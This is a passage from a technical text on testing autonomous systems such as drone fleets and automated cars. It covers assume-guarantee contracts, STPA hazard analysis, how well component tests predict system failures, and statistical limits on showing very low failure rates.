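3. Suppose some guarantee eventually breaks, and take the first step at which this happens. Both parts had kept their guarantees until then, so both assumptions held, and by point 2 neither part can break its guarantee now. This is a contradiction, so no guarantee ever breaks.

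Testers should check the start-up state, which is easy to forget, and whether each part depends only on the other's earlier outputs. They may also want to know what happens after a single breach, such as the vehicle briefly reaching 22 m/s on a steep hill, because the proof gives no reason to expect a recovery.

This reasoning works for requirements that something bad never happens, because any violation has a first moment, but not for requirements that something good eventually happens. For example, two drones that keep giving way to each other both satisfy their contracts, yet the fleet remains stuck. Engineers need a separate rule for breaking such ties, and testers need a scenario in which a tie occurs.

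Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) write in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that little work exists on how to find contracts, and that finding them is much harder than using given ones, especially in the circular case. Their method searches for the contracts and the controllers at the same time, but it covers only networks of linear systems that affect one another weakly.

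### Hazard analysis of control loops

The engineers could calculate the missing line as soon as they thought of the reaction time, but a list of parts might never have led them to think of it. In failure modes and effects analysis, a common method, engineers go through such a list and ask how each part could break and what would follow, but nothing broke in the stopping-distance example.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that starts from control loops instead, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In a control loop, a controller sends commands to some process, receives feedback from it, and chooses its commands using an internal model of the state of the process. The scheduler is a controller in this sense, and its internal model is its record of which drone is in which block. The analysis has four steps:

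1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the fleet, one hazard is two drones in one block.
2. Draw the control loops, including those that involve people.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. For each hazardous case, work out how it could come about.

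The command that gives drone 5 a block is hazardous if drone 4 is still inside it. This could happen because the order to leave arrived late, a gust blew drone 4 back in, or drone 4 reported a wrong position. Only the last requires a faulty part. Each scenario also suggests a contract line, such as the 2-second limit on the radio link.

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, so engineers have to rank them another way before using them in a test plan. They could reasonably rank them by how bad the outcome is and, among equally bad ones, put those with the least protection first.

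| Rank | Interaction to test | Worst outcome | Existing protection | Cheapest useful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order to leave a block arrives late | Collision | 12-second wait | Real scheduler, simulated drones |
| 2 | Gust blows a drone back into a block it has left | Collision | 12-second wait, obstacle detectors | One drone in wind, then simulation |
| 3 | All drones request new blocks after a radio outage | Forced landings | Battery reserve | Real scheduler, simulated drones |

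The ranking depends on judgement, and another team might swap the top two lines. STPA also does not guarantee a complete list. If the analysts leave the video recorder out of their diagram because it controls nothing, they may miss the delay. Asking how a brake command could arrive too late makes them more likely to catch it, but someone still has to know what else runs on the computer.

### Tests that come from contracts

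A contract can also serve as a test specification. Its assumptions define the inputs to supply, and its guarantees are the oracle. Blundell and colleagues tried this on the software that carries out plans on K9, a NASA planetary rover. The program had 35,000 lines of C++ and several threads (parts that run at the same time). The team divided it into two components.

The team had already used a model of the design to derive what one component must do for the whole to satisfy a given requirement. The requirement was that one thread add events to a queue only after the main thread had sent it conditions to check. The derived assumption was that it would always set a certain flag first. The team tested each component alone, with a small program making random calls in place of the other, and found that the thread sometimes skipped the flag. This happened because a plan can contain empty conditions,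 which the design model had left out.

The whole program still satisfied the requirement, so no check of that requirement on the assembled program would have exposed the mismatch. Whether this is an advantage of the method depends on the tester's purpose. A tester who only wants to know whether the rover is safe has spent time on a harmless discrepancy. But the discrepancy might have caused harm after a later change to the other component, and the developers were able to correct it early.

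Blundell and colleagues also describe a way to learn more from an expensive run of the whole system. Testers record the run, separate the record into what each part did, and check each part's record against the contract. If one record violates the assumption, the same events in a different order could have caused a failure, even though this run passed. For the fleet, an order to leave that took 5 seconds to arrive would count as a warning, even if drone 4 happened to be leaving already. Blundell and colleagues do not measure how many faults the approach finds per hour of testing, which they say would be hard to do.

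Contracts can also help testers combine several small tests into one. Contract theory has an operation called merging, which *Pacti* (2023) describes as a way to enforce several views of a part at the same time, such as its function and its timing. Graebener and colleagues apply merging to tests. In one of their examples, a car has to change lanes in front of another car in one test and behind another car in a second. In the merged test, it has to move into the gap between two cars.

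Running two tests at the same time is not always enough. In their other example, a car turning left must wait for an oncoming car in one test and for a pedestrian in the other. If both are in the way the whole time, the car passes both tests by waiting, and nobody can tell whether it detected the pedestrian. The merged test therefore needs a moment when only the oncoming car is in the way and another when only the pedestrian is. To reach such moments, an algorithm controls the other road users in response to what the car does. In the published run, the car waits for only the oncoming car at steps 8 and 12, and for only the pedestrian at step 21.

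The savings could be large where each run is expensive, as with a trial of twelve drones, but they are mostly undemonstrated so far. Both examples are simulations on a grid, and the algorithm merges two tests that someone has already specified. Finding the smallest set of runs that covers a long list of tests is a combinatorial problem that the paper leaves to future work. A failure in a merged test may also take longer to diagnose.

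A later paper by Badithela, Graebener and colleagues (2023), *Reasoning over Test Specifications using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, also covers splitting tests. It pairs the system's specification with the aim of the test, and uses the quotient to split the aim, the system or both. Its examples are a driving scenario and aircraft flying in formation. On a limited budget, splitting may be the more useful operation, because it can turn part of an ensemble test into a cheaper test of a subsystem.

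### Learned parts without a complete specification

All of this requires engineers to write down what each part guarantees. They cannot do so completely for a learned perception model, because nobody can define a cable, for example, in terms of pixels. No finite set of images can establish that the model meets a contract such as "finds any obstacle within 60 m", even though the contract looks precise.

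One approach is to specify what the rest of the system needs from perception instead of defining correct perception. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) was an early proposal to include neural networks in assume-guarantee reasoning, but it left open how a contract for the network relates to the safety of the whole system. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues answer that question for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

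The researchers removed the network and the camera from their model and kept the controller and the plane's motion. They first confirmed that the plane was safe with perfect estimates. Then they allowed any estimates, worked backwards from the unsafe states, and computed the weakest assumption, which rules out only the sequences of estimates that could lead to an accident.

The result tolerates many errors. When the plane is well to the right of the line and heading further right, three of the nine possible estimates in the coarsest model are acceptable, including one that places the plane in the middle of the taxiway. All three make the controller turn left. A tester who marks every inexact estimate as a failure would therefore reject a network that is good enough for this controller. The computed assumptions were also small. In the coarsest model, the assumption had 7 states, while the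 controller and plane had 99. However, the guarantee is only as good as the model, which divides positions and angles into a few intervals.

The other difficulty is showing that the real network meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible, and propose checking the network's estimates while the plane is moving and stopping the plane if they violate the assumption. In their probabilistic model, which uses results on 11,108 images, the monitored plane never became unsafe. However, the probability that the monitor would intervene approached 1 as the journey got longer, though it rose more slowly for a more accurate network. Such interruptions can cause problems of their own when many machines stop at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

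Engineers can also replace the absolute guarantee with a probability. If the vehicle in the stopping-distance example may fail to stop for at most 0.1% of obstacles, they could allow the detector to fail for 0.08%, the computer for 0.01% and the brakes for 0.01%. The sum is a valid upper limit on the vehicle's failure rate, as it was for the twelve drones, as long as the list of contracts is complete and the percentages are right for the conditions in which the vehicle drives.

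A probabilistic contract for perception needs separate probabilities for each operating condition, such as bright or dark light. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analysed TaxiNet separately for bright and dark images. It estimated the plane's heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They combined these error rates with a model of the controller and the plane, and calculated the worst-case probability that a plane that probably starts out centred and straight would stray too far from the centre line within 40 time steps. It was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 30.7%, which is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one.

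Watson and colleagues also give a rule for longer journeys. If every stretch has an error probability of at most ε and ends with the plane in one of the starting states assumed for the next, then k stretches have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1% and ten stretches, the error probability is at most 9.6%. However, the model draws a new error at random at every step. A smear on the lens may cause the same error in twenty images in a row, and the calculated probability could then be badly wrong.

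Zheng and colleagues accept that a contract for a learned part documents what engineers expect without guaranteeing it. They want the contract to cover the units, how long an output stays valid, the uncertainty and the operating conditions, and they want the part to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. This helps most when a simple instrument can check the assumption. A light meter can detect that it is too dark for the drone's detector, but no instrument can detect that a cable looks unlike any in the training images. The objection still holds for unfamiliar inputs, and only testing on new images and in real flight can reduce the uncertainty about them.

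Contracts are even harder to write for agents built on language models. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rely on assumptions which such agents weaken. An agent may choose its tools and information sources while it runs, so there is no fixed interface to write a contract for, and outputs that are each valid may conflict when combined. The paper concludes that broad claims about the whole system lack support, but that testers may be able to support narrower ones, for example about a limited mission or constraints that software enforces during operation. A fleet owner who replaced the scheduler with such an agent would probably have to keep the block rule in ordinary code.

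### When the breakdown is wrong

The clearest sign that a requirement was broken down badly is a system test that fails even though every part met its contract. The failures in IEE's driving software were of this kind. More component tests won't help in such cases. The engineers have to look for an assumption that no part guarantees, a quantity that no contract mentions, or an error in the calculation that connects the parts to the whole.

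They can do this only if they recorded the right quantities. Suppose the test vehicle hits the obstacle and the log contains only its speed and position. The engineers might blame the detector and spend weeks retraining it. If the log also has the time of detection, the time of the brake command and the deceleration, they will see that the vehicle detected the obstacle at 60 m, issued the brake command 1.5 s later and decelerated at 6 m/s². Of these, only the 1.5 s delay has no limit in any contract. Every system test should therefore record each quantity that appears in a contract and the load on anything the parts share.

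A test that passes despite a broken contract is harder to interpret. The contract may be stricter than necessary, as an exact-match requirement would be for TaxiNet, or the test may have passed by luck. Engineers can tell which by recalculating with the value they observed. If the brakes achieved only 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 + 40 = 50 m to stop, so they could relax the contract if nobody else has used the margin.

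When engineers find that the contracts are missing a line, they should add it and test it at the lowest level where it can fail, which for the shared computer is the bench. If system tests keep failing even though no contract is broken, the contracts are probably still far from complete, and good component results are little evidence of how often the whole system will fail.

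## How well component results predict system failures

The owner of the example fleet would rather know in advance how well component tests predict system failures, because it is expensive to find out only when system tests fail while every contract holds. A component test is worth funding only to the extent that its result changes the estimate of how often the drone or the fleet will fail. The result can mislead in either direction, because a machine may work despite a component that did badly in its test, or crash although the component did well. Most of the evidence comes from automated driving, usually in simulators and always with one car at a time.

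### Errors that the rest of the car absorbs

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a simulated car failed when random errors were added to the output of one module at a time. The car ran Pylot, open-source driving software with separate modules for perception (where the surrounding objects are), prediction (where those objects will go), planning (the car's own path) and control (steering, throttle and brakes). The tests used 100 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator in which the car had driven normally before errors were added, and each experiment was repeated three times. The table gives the average share of runs that failed.

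| What they altered | Small errors | Moderate errors | Extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: size or position of the box around each object | 3% (up to 10%) | 6% (up to 20%) | 19% (up to 50%) |
| Prediction: points on other vehicles' paths | 1% (up to 0.1 m) | 17% (up to 0.5 m) | 45% (up to 1 m) |
| Planning: points on the car's own path | 3% (up to 0.1 m) | 15% (up to 0.2 m) | 31% (up to 0.5 m) |

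(The 6% looks like a slip, since the three repeats gave 3%, 1% and 9%, which average 4%.)

With moderate errors, the car avoided failure in at least 83% of runs on average, so a tester who counted every such error as a system failure would usually be wrong. According to the paper, this is because the other modules tolerate some errors and many errors don't matter. For example, if perception misses a distant vehicle nowhere near the car's path, the car drives on as before.

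The table doesn't show which module most needs testing. A 1 m error in prediction and a 50% error in a box are not equally likely, so a tester would have to know how often each module makes errors of that size to compare them. The researchers moved and resized the boxes but never deleted one, so the experiment doesn't cover a detector that misses an object.

### Collisions with several modules at fault

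In the same paper, the researchers ran two existing search tools, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, which look for collisions without considering what happens inside the software. Each ran for six hours, starting from four basic scenarios: joining a highway, leaving one, and turning left and right at a junction without signals. They then checked which modules had made errors before each collision.

| Tool | Perception only | Prediction only | Planning only | Control only | No single module | Total |
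|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 47 | 98 |
| BehAVExplor | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 190 | 265 |

In most of the 47 and the 190 unassigned collisions, several modules made errors in the half-second before impact, so these were not interaction failures, in which every module works. The paper attributes a collision to a module only if no other module erred in that half-second. It does not separately count collisions in which no module erred, if there were any, so the table cannot be used to estimate the probability of an interaction failure.

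The definition of an error is also debatable. In the main experiments, the prediction module has erred if it is wrong by more than 0.1 m, with less weight given to errors on distant objects, although errors of up to 0.1 m caused failures in only 1% of the noise runs. The perception formula multiplies the overlap between the detected and true boxes by a weight that falls from 1 beside the car to 0 at the edge of the sensor's range, averages the results, and subtracts the average from 1. Anything above 0.5 is an error. If the only other vehicle is at 60% of the range and perception locates it perfectly, the result is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the formula as printed counts a perfect detection as an error. Some collisions recorded as having several faulty modules may therefore have had only one, or none.

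*MoDitector* is a tool that searches for collisions caused by a chosen module. It favours scenarios in which that module makes large errors, the others make small ones and the car comes close to hitting something. In three-hour runs, it found an average of 216.7 single-module failures over the four scenarios, compared with 79.0 for the best of the other tools. To check whether it had identified the right module, the researchers replayed the collisions with the faulty output corrected. This prevented 89% of the collisions attributed to perception and 89% of those attributed to prediction. For planning and control, they substituted immediate braking, which prevented every collision, but braking would prevent many collisions whichever module was at fault.

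Testers outside this experiment have trouble locating faults too. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who work on testing autonomous driving systems, 59% of them at research institutes. About 30% of the follow-up responses asked for more comprehensive test criteria. One respondent complained that system tests readily give an outcome but make it hard to find which part went wrong. Another said that tests without feedback make it hard to measure how a perception error affects later modules. These are single remarks, but they describe the difficulty well. Component tests locate an error without showing whether it matters to the system, while system tests show that something matters without locating the error. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) recommends that system tests concentrate on problems that arise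 between modules.

### Offline and closed-loop tests

An offline test runs a learned model on stored images and compares its answers with the correct ones. In a closed-loop test, the model's answers steer a real or simulated car, so each answer affects what the camera sees next. Researchers have compared the two for years and reached different conclusions.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car, varying the training data, network depth and training method. They compared each network's mean squared steering error on recorded driving with the share of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. The correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Two networks had similar steering errors on the recorded driving, but one crashed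 in every trial and the other completed most of them.

The figure of 0.39 covers only the half of the networks with the lowest offline error, and leaving out the worst candidates usually weakens a correlation. Still, developers choosing between several decent networks face this same comparison. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recorded driver's steering included deliberate disturbances, and to 0.77 when the recordings also came from cameras pointing to the left and right. Both changes show the network what a car sees after it has strayed from the expert's course. An error measure that only checked whether the network chose left, right or straight on gave a correlation of 0.65, even with the original recordings.

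*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, compared pass-or-fail results from offline and closed-loop tests of two publicly available steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur. Each network drove 50 random scenarios in a simulator. A network failed offline if its steering differed from that of the simulator's autopilot by an average of 2.5 degrees or more, and failed in the closed loop if the car strayed about 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. The cars strayed in 87% of cases, many of which had passed offline. The researchers attributed this to small errors that accumulate while the car is driving, which an offline test cannot show. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, added a third network, and passing offline but failing in the closed loop became the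 most common result. Large offline errors did lead to severe violations in the closed loop. These results suggest taking an offline failure seriously but putting little trust in a pass.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) dispute this in a replication, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*. They objected that the autopilot had taken a different course from the networks, so its steering was not the correct answer for the images the networks saw, and that errors were averaged over a whole run, most of which may have gone well. They tested Autumn and Chauffeur on a small radio-controlled car on an 11 m track and on a simulated copy of it. For each network in each setting, they had 18 runs without a failure and 18 in which fog, noise or other damage to the images made the car leave the track. They averaged the steering error over only the three seconds before the car left,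 and took the correct steering from the most similar image in the training data.

Offline and closed-loop results now agreed in 94% of the simulated runs for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. With the real car, they agreed in 83% of runs for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur, though the paper's table implies 81% for Chauffeur. When the team averaged over whole runs again, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's, according to the table (the text gives different figures).

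This is good evidence against the claim that failures leave no trace in offline errors, but weaker evidence that offline tests could have predicted the failures, which is what a budget planner needs to know. Stocco and colleagues could choose the right three seconds only because they knew when the car had left the track. The images came from the failed drives, so the system test had already been run. A fair trial of prediction would apply the same three-second average to every stretch of every run, including the successful ones, and count the false alarms.

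*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, was more sceptical. It concluded that offline testing alone is not viable, because steering predictions transferred from simulator to real car more reliably than driving behaviour did. All of these comparisons concern networks that turn images directly into steering, so the "component" is most of the driving software. A detector that feeds a separate planner may be easier or harder to judge offline.

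### Why average accuracy misleads

A simple example illustrates the dispute over averaging. Suppose a car drives for a minute with a steering error of 0.5 degrees, except in the last three seconds, when the error is 12.5 degrees and the car leaves the road. The average error is (57 × 0.5 + 3 × 12.5) / 60 = 1.1 degrees, well within the limit of 2.5 degrees.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are isolated or clustered. Suppose the drone's detector misses a cable in 5% of frames, and the drone is in danger if the detector misses ten frames in a row. At 20 frames per second and 5 m/s, the drone flies 2.5 m during those ten frames. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses any given ten frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. If the detector instead sees some cables in every frame and others in none, the chance is 5%.

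Real detectors lie in between. In a simple model where a miss follows a miss with fixed probability r, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05 × r⁹.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (r) | Chance that ten given frames are all misses |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% |

All four detectors have an accuracy of 95%. Testers can estimate r from video by counting how many missed frames immediately follow another miss, but not from shuffled still images, which many detection benchmarks use. Using a single r is also a simplification, because glare from a low sun may last for the whole approach.

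Steering errors behave similarly. Codevilla and colleagues point out that random errors make a car wobble slightly around the right course, while a lasting bias to one side will end in a crash. This is another reason to be cautious about the noise experiment in *MoDitector*, because random errors are probably less dangerous than the persistent errors of a real detector in bad light.

### Inputs that come from the neighbours

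The detector's miss rate also depends on what the rest of the drone sends it. In *Theory of Software Reliability Based on Components*, Hamlet, Mason and Woit (2001) addressed a similar problem in ordinary software. A component's developer cannot know how buyers will use it, so cannot give a single failure rate that holds for all of them. But if every buyer had to test the component again, they would lose much of the benefit of buying it. The paper proposes that the developer measure the failure rate separately for different classes of input, and that buyers later supply how often each class occurs in their own system. For a chain of components, the calculation is as follows.

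1. For each component, the developer measures the failure rate in each class of input, and how inputs in that class turn into outputs.
2. The system's designer estimates how often each class reaches the first component, and calculates how often each class of output leaves it.
3. Those outputs are the next component's inputs. The designer combines their frequencies with that component's failure rates, and continues down the chain.

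Suppose the detector misses 1% of cables in sharp images and 20% in blurred ones. In the developer's test set, 2% of images are blurred, so the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.4%. On the drone, the flight controller determines how much the camera shakes. With this controller, 5% of images are blurred in calm air and 60% in gusts, and the air is gusty 20% of the time. The share of blurred images is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, and the miss rate is 0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 20% = 4.0%, nearly three times the rate in the test set. If an update to the flight controller halves the blur in gusts, the miss rate falls to 2.9% without any change to the detector.

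The method assumes that the failure rate within a class is the same in every system. This is doubtful for learned models, because "blurred" covers many kinds of image and the drone may produce a kind that the developer never tried. The chain calculation also leaves out feedback, in which a late detection changes the flight path and therefore the next image. The rise from 0.39 to 0.77 in Codevilla's experiment suggests that feedback can matter a great deal, because the better recordings contained the views that a network's own mistakes would give it. The fleet's owner should therefore record the detector's inputs during real or simulated flights, use those recordings as the component test set, and add new ones when a neighbouring part changes.

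### Scores that reflect the effect on the system

Testers can score a detector by its effect on the planned path rather than counting every missed object equally. They run the planner once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output, then measure how far apart the two paths are. Missing a cable 40 m to one side leaves the path unchanged, so the difference is zero, but missing one 8 m ahead gives a path straight through the cable and a large difference.

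Such a score is specific to one planner, so testers have to recalculate it when the planner changes. It also misses the planner's own faults. If the planner would hit the cable even with perfect information, the two paths match and the detector gets a perfect score. Even a sensible weighting may not predict anything. Codevilla and colleagues expected errors to matter more at high speed and to add up when they were in the same direction, but neither weighting by speed nor adding up errors over successive frames improved the correlation with successful driving. So testers should check a new score against system results before they rely on it.

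A more ambitious remedy is to calculate the probability of system failure from the detector's error table, which records how often the detector gives each answer in each situation. Watson and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft. Testers look up the probability of each detector output in the machine's current state, work out what the controller would do and which state would follow, then repeat the process from there. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in an accident.

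Suppose the drone must detect a cable before coming within 4 m of it, and the detector has one chance to do so in each of four distance bands.

| Distance to the cable | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10–12 m | 40% |
| 8–10 m | 20% |
| 6–8 m | 10% |
| 4–6 m | 5% |

If the misses are independent, the drone fails to detect the cable in time with probability 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.04%. If instead every cable that the detector misses in one band is one it also missed further out, half of those missed in each band are missed again in the next, and the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. The table is compatible with both figures, which differ by a factor of 125. To narrow the range, testers need a table built from whole approaches, showing how often the detector misses a cable in each band after missing it in every earlier band. This costs little extra if they already have the video.

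### Measuring predictive value on a small paired sample

Component results predict system failures better for some machines than for others, so the published figures aren't enough to determine how well they do so for the example fleet. The owner can measure this with a small sample of system runs, recording a component result from each run as well.

1. Choose perhaps 40 scenarios, including some difficult ones, and decide in advance what counts as a failure for each component and for the drone.
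2. Run the complete drone in each scenario, in simulation where that is good enough, and record the inputs and outputs of every component.
3. Score each component on the inputs it actually received.
4. Count the runs in a two-by-two table, and compare how often the drone failed when some component had failed and when all had passed.

A simulated run need not be expensive. *MoDitector* took about three minutes per scenario, so 40 runs at that speed would take two hours. The result might look like this:

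| | Drone failed | Drone succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some component failed | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| All components passed | 3 | 27 | 10% |

Here the component scores help predict whether the drone fails. It failed in 60% of the runs with a component failure and 10% of the runs without one. Component failures accompanied six of the nine drone failures, and more component testing would not have caught the other three. Those three failures, out of 30 runs without a component failure, give a first estimate of 10% for the interaction probability, which is the chance that the whole fails when every part has worked as required. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 27%. The owner also shouldn't quote the 10% as a rate in service, because the sample deliberately included difficult scenarios.

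A good drone may not fail in any of 40 runs. The owner can then compare the component scores with a measurement that varies from run to run, such as how close the drone came to the cable. If the components rarely fail, the owner can insert errors on purpose, as in *MoDitector*, but should copy their size and duration from recorded errors and include some complete misses. Anyone who adjusts the scores or limits after seeing the table needs a few new runs to check that the relation still holds, because almost any score will fit 40 results with enough adjustment.

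The same comparison works one level up, between single-drone results and simulated fleet trials. At either level, if the system fails about equally often whether or not its parts passed, more tests of the parts, such as another night of detector runs, will hardly change the estimate of how often the system fails. The owner should then improve how the parts are scored or the inputs they are tested on, or spend the money on testing the assembled system.

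## How many tests a claim needs and when to stop

Forty runs narrowed the example fleet's interaction probability only to between 2% and 27%. Most safety requirements are far stricter than that. A short calculation gives the number of runs they require. It applies to one level at a time, whether a run is a detector's approach to a cable, a flight by one drone or an inspection by all twelve.

### The failure-free bound

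Suppose a drone fails in each run with probability p. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the owner needs enough runs that a drone with p = 1% would complete them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% this gives 298.1, so the owner needs 299 runs without a failure. For p = 0.1% the owner needs 2,995. The number of runs is close to 3/p when p is small, so a claim with a p ten times smaller needs about ten times as many runs.

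The 95% means a drone that fails 1% of the time or more will pass at most 5% of such tests. It is not the probability that this drone fails less than 1% of the time, which also depends on what the owner knew about the drone beforehand.

A good drone can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the allowed rate, it completes all 299 runs without a failure with probability 0.998²⁹⁹ = 55%, so the owner would wrongly reject it almost half the time. Plans that allow one or two failures reject good drones less often but take longer.

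| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance that a drone with a 1% failure rate passes | Chance that a drone with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 87% |

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, that testers draw them from the operational profile, and that the system stays the same throughout.

Runs that share conditions are not independent. Suppose the owner flies ten runs on each of 30 days, and the day's wind determines whether all ten succeed or all ten fail. The 300 runs then provide only as much information as 30 independent runs, and 30 successes show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

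A wrong profile can do as much damage. If 15 of the 299 runs took place at dusk, the results are compatible with a failure rate of 18% at dusk, because a drone with that failure rate would still complete all 15 runs 5% of the time. If the fleet then does 30% of its work at dusk, it could fail in more than 5% of inspections. Testers can run more tests in rare conditions and reweight the results, but they still need to know how common those conditions are.

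The last assumption is hardest to meet for learned systems, which, according to the National Academies, need regular retraining in service. It is harder still for agents that keep a memory because, as Richard and colleagues point out, they differ from one week to the next even if nobody has declared a change.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why this approach doesn't work for the strictest requirements. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait over a million years on average for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure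 would also give only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

Faster-than-real-time testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so this saves no time. The fleet's scheduler lies in between. Suppose it receives one request a minute and a computer can simulate each in a tenth of a second. A ten-hour day then takes one minute to simulate, and showing that the scheduler fails on fewer than one day in 10,000 takes 29,956 simulated days, or about three weeks of computing. The result covers only the kinds of day that someone thought to simulate.

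Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

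They think the extreme requirements may be sensible even though nobody can test for them. A rate of one failure per billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

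### Test miles for automated cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this argument to automated cars, using the failure-free formula with miles as the runs. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

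More ambitious claims require far more driving. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at 1.09 per 100 million miles means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the study succeeds if they are, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Claims about more common events require much less driving. For reported injuries, 3.9 million failure-free miles would show that the cars match the human rate, though showing a 20% improvement would still take 161 million. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 299 runs above to 69.

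Ten years later, vehicles have actually driven some of these distances. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Even if ordinary bad luck would have raised Waymo's count to nine, the difference would be large. The count could still rise because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

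The total is very close to RAND's 275 million only by coincidence, and the match means little. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies and the cars stay the same, whereas Waymo has changed its software, for example after the San Francisco blackout. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo still lacks the miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 years.

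Waymo compiled those statistics itself. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US car insurers, covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Reporting rules complicate the comparison, since the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 recorded crashes to the police.

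Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about injuries or deaths. There are now strong statistics on injuries, but they come from a commercial service and arrived only after the cars had carried passengers for years. They also provide little information about interaction failures. For example, a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine during a blackout may never appear in a crash rate. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Philip Koopman objects that aggregate safety figures can play down unusual situations and traffic jams.

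### What prior evidence can add

Before the first run, engineers usually have component results, contract calculations and experience with earlier versions, which may justify some confidence. Bayesian inference lets them use that confidence, but they normally have to specify how probable they consider every possible failure rate, and few could defend that much detail.

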